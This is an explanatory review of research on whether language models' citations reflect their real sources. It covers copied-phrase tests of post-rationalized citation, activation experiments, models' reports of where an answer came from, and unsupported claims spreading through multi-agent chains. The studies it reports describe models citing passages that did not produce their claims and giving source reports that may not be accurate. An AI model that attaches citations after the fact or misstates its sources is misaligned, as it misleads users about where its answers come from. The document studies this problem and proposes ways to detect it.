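Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model's citations depend on the content of the cited documents. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, and supplied five Wikipedia passages for each question from Natural Questions. After the model answered, they copied a phrase it had cited (usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin") to the end of another passage and asked again. The phrase alone was not evidence for the answer, so they took a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

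Khan and Bhuyan repeated this test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with four question sets, in the experiment where they moved a citation from the Heath Ledger article to a cartoon summary. They subtracted the citations that each passage received without the added words.

| Passage that received the phrase | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 2.1–10.8% |
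| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 2.9–14.8% |
| Cited for a different statement | 55% | 10.6–19.7% |

The 57% figure from the 2024 paper is the share of altered passages that the model cited. The summary of the paper describes it as a share of citations, but it does not mean that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The missing control can make a large difference. Khan and Bhuyan chose passages that the answer had already cited for something else, so the citation rate without the added words was 100%. With the added words, it was 79% to 90%, counting any citation of the passage. The lower figures in the table count only citations attached to the copied statement.

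The citation format probably explains part of the remaining gap. Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one was 3 points worse on questions about web text. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more, but not a small one.

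Some of these citations may have a more innocent explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied.

Experiments on a model's internal activations suggest that citing and answering are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant one-sentence document or an unrelated one, and then copied activations between the two runs. Changing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, so the model seems to cite largely because the document and the question mention the same thing. When the researchers amplified the parts of the network involved in citing by 20%, the model added over 90%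 of the citations it had missed, and its answers stayed almost as accurate.

None of this directly measures how often a model cites a passage that supports its claim but didn't lead it to make that claim. In the copied-phrase test, the altered passage doesn't support the answer. When Abbas and colleagues changed the numbers, the passages contradicted any answer from memory. They found that the four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Models probably also cite documents that happen to agree with what they remember, but how often they do this in ordinary use is unknown.

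### Labelling unsupported statements

Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from memory, it should "cite itself" or leave out the citation. A developer could approximate this by labelling the model as the source of every statement that the documents don't support. This works well for the claim that the Boeing 717 carries up to 117 passengers, because the reader learns that the supplied facts don't include the figure and can look it up.

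Like CoPE's parametric share, the label "from the model's memory" leaves out remembered facts that the text supports and includes inferences and misreadings. "Not found in the supplied documents" would be more accurate.

Abbas and colleagues tried to detect claims from memory by comparing the model's predictions for a number with and without the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method averaged 0.79 across six models. Even this was not good enough for labelling. If missing a claim from memory is $c$ times as costly as a false alarm, labelling helps only when the share of labels that are right exceeds

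$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

If both kinds of error count equally, the threshold is 50%, and the highest share for any model was 45%. If a miss counts three times as much, the threshold falls to 25%. Labelling then reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for each of the other five models. The main problem is that the method detects whether a model can answer from memory, and a model often follows the passage even when it can.

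A developer could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) asked four open models whether each answer had come from the document or from their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. But replacing the stored internal state for the question and answer with the state from another run always changed the report to match that run. The reports therefore depend on internal state left over from producing the answer, which makes them more promising than guesses made afterwards.

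The model's reports about its sources may still be inaccurate. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the researchers expected the model to report "context" and kept only the runs in which it did. They had no independent evidence that the model had used the document. They acknowledge that the stored state may reflect whether supporting evidence was available, whether the model used it, or both.

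### How a remembered fact gains a source

All of these records can mislead when one model's output becomes another model's input. Suppose GPT-4o summarises the four facts about the Boeing 717 and adds from memory that the plane carries up to 117 passengers. A second agent receives only the summary. When a user asks about the plane's capacity, the agent answers "up to 117" and cites the summary.

The citation is correct because the summary contains the figure. The second model may also have got the figure from the summary, since it might not have known the capacity otherwise. But neither model was given a source document containing the figure. Labeling unsupported statements in the second call wouldn't reveal this problem either.

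Joining the logs of the two calls links the original facts to the summary and the summary to the answer, but those links don't establish that the answer derives from the original facts. While W3C's working group was finishing the standard, Moreau (2013) wrote to a colleague that the group had no consensus on whether derivation carries over from one link to the next. Here it doesn't, because the figure 117 first appears in the summary. Anyone who has the first call's prompt can confirm this by searching the original facts for "117".

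Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims that Wikipedia neither confirmed nor refuted through five agents, each of which summarised the previous agent's text. When all five agents used the same model, the share of unsupported added details rose from 20.7% after the first agent to 31.1% after the fifth. With five different models, it rose from 6.0% to 59.0%.

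In a second version, agents passed on each claim with its support status, source, evidence and history. The share of added details in the same-model chains stayed at about 2%. The extra information may not fully explain this result, because these agents also had to return the claim in a separate field, which could have encouraged them to copy it.

The agents kept this information intact in 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage. If errors were independent and nobody restored what was lost, the information would survive all five stages only about 60% of the time. It would be safer for the program that runs the agents to store it.

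### An illustration with three rewrites

A simple calculation shows how quickly remembered facts could build up. This is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose three models rewrite a text in turn, and 30% of the facts in each new version come from that model's memory. The share that still derives from the original documents is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343$$

or about 34%.

| Version | From the original documents | Added in this rewrite | Added in earlier rewrites |
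|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Third | 34.3% | 30% | 35.7% |

Most of the text looks sourced because the last model's prompt supports 70% of the facts in it, but just over half of those supported facts came from an earlier model's memory.

The calculation assumes that every fact has one source, that no model adds a fact already in the original documents, and that nobody supplies new documents along the way. It also assumes that each model is as likely to keep an added fact as an original one. The 30% comes from Tao and colleagues' estimate for descriptions of Wikipedia topics. That estimate counts unsupported sentences, which the model did not necessarily remember.

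The constant 30% is probably the weakest assumption. If every agent in Cao and Dou's same-model chains had added details at the first agent's rate, the unsupported share would have reached about 69% after five stages, not 31%. A model that reads its own summary may have little left to add. The chain of different models came closer to the illustration's pattern, although its agents added details at very different rates.

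### Does part of every output lack an origin?

Every part of an output has an origin, because what a model remembers came from its training data even if nobody can identify the document. The claim that every output has some part whose origin no log can establish is more plausible, but it is still too strong if it refers to the words or facts in an answer.

Verbatim quotation is the clearest exception. W3C treats quotation as a kind of derivation in which someone copies all or part of an entity. If an answer repeats a 40-word sentence from a company's private memo in the prompt, a program can find the match. The model almost certainly didn't produce the same words by chance, and it can't have remembered them if the memo was never in its training data. The same reasoning applies to a random ten-digit invoice number, even when the model paraphrases the rest of the sentence.

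A match between an answer and the supplied text is weaker evidence of copying when the text is famous, such as the opening of a well-known speech, because the model may be able to recite it from memory. A developer can remove this doubt by having the model give only the location of a passage and having an ordinary program paste in the text. The log can then record the source of the quotation as a fact, because the program did the copying.

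Even then, the log doesn't show why the model chose that passage. The choice depends on the question, the other passages and the weights. A model might quote a sentence because it agrees with what the model remembers and leave out another that contradicts it. To check for this, a reader has to look at the passages the model didn't quote, which a complete log also contains.
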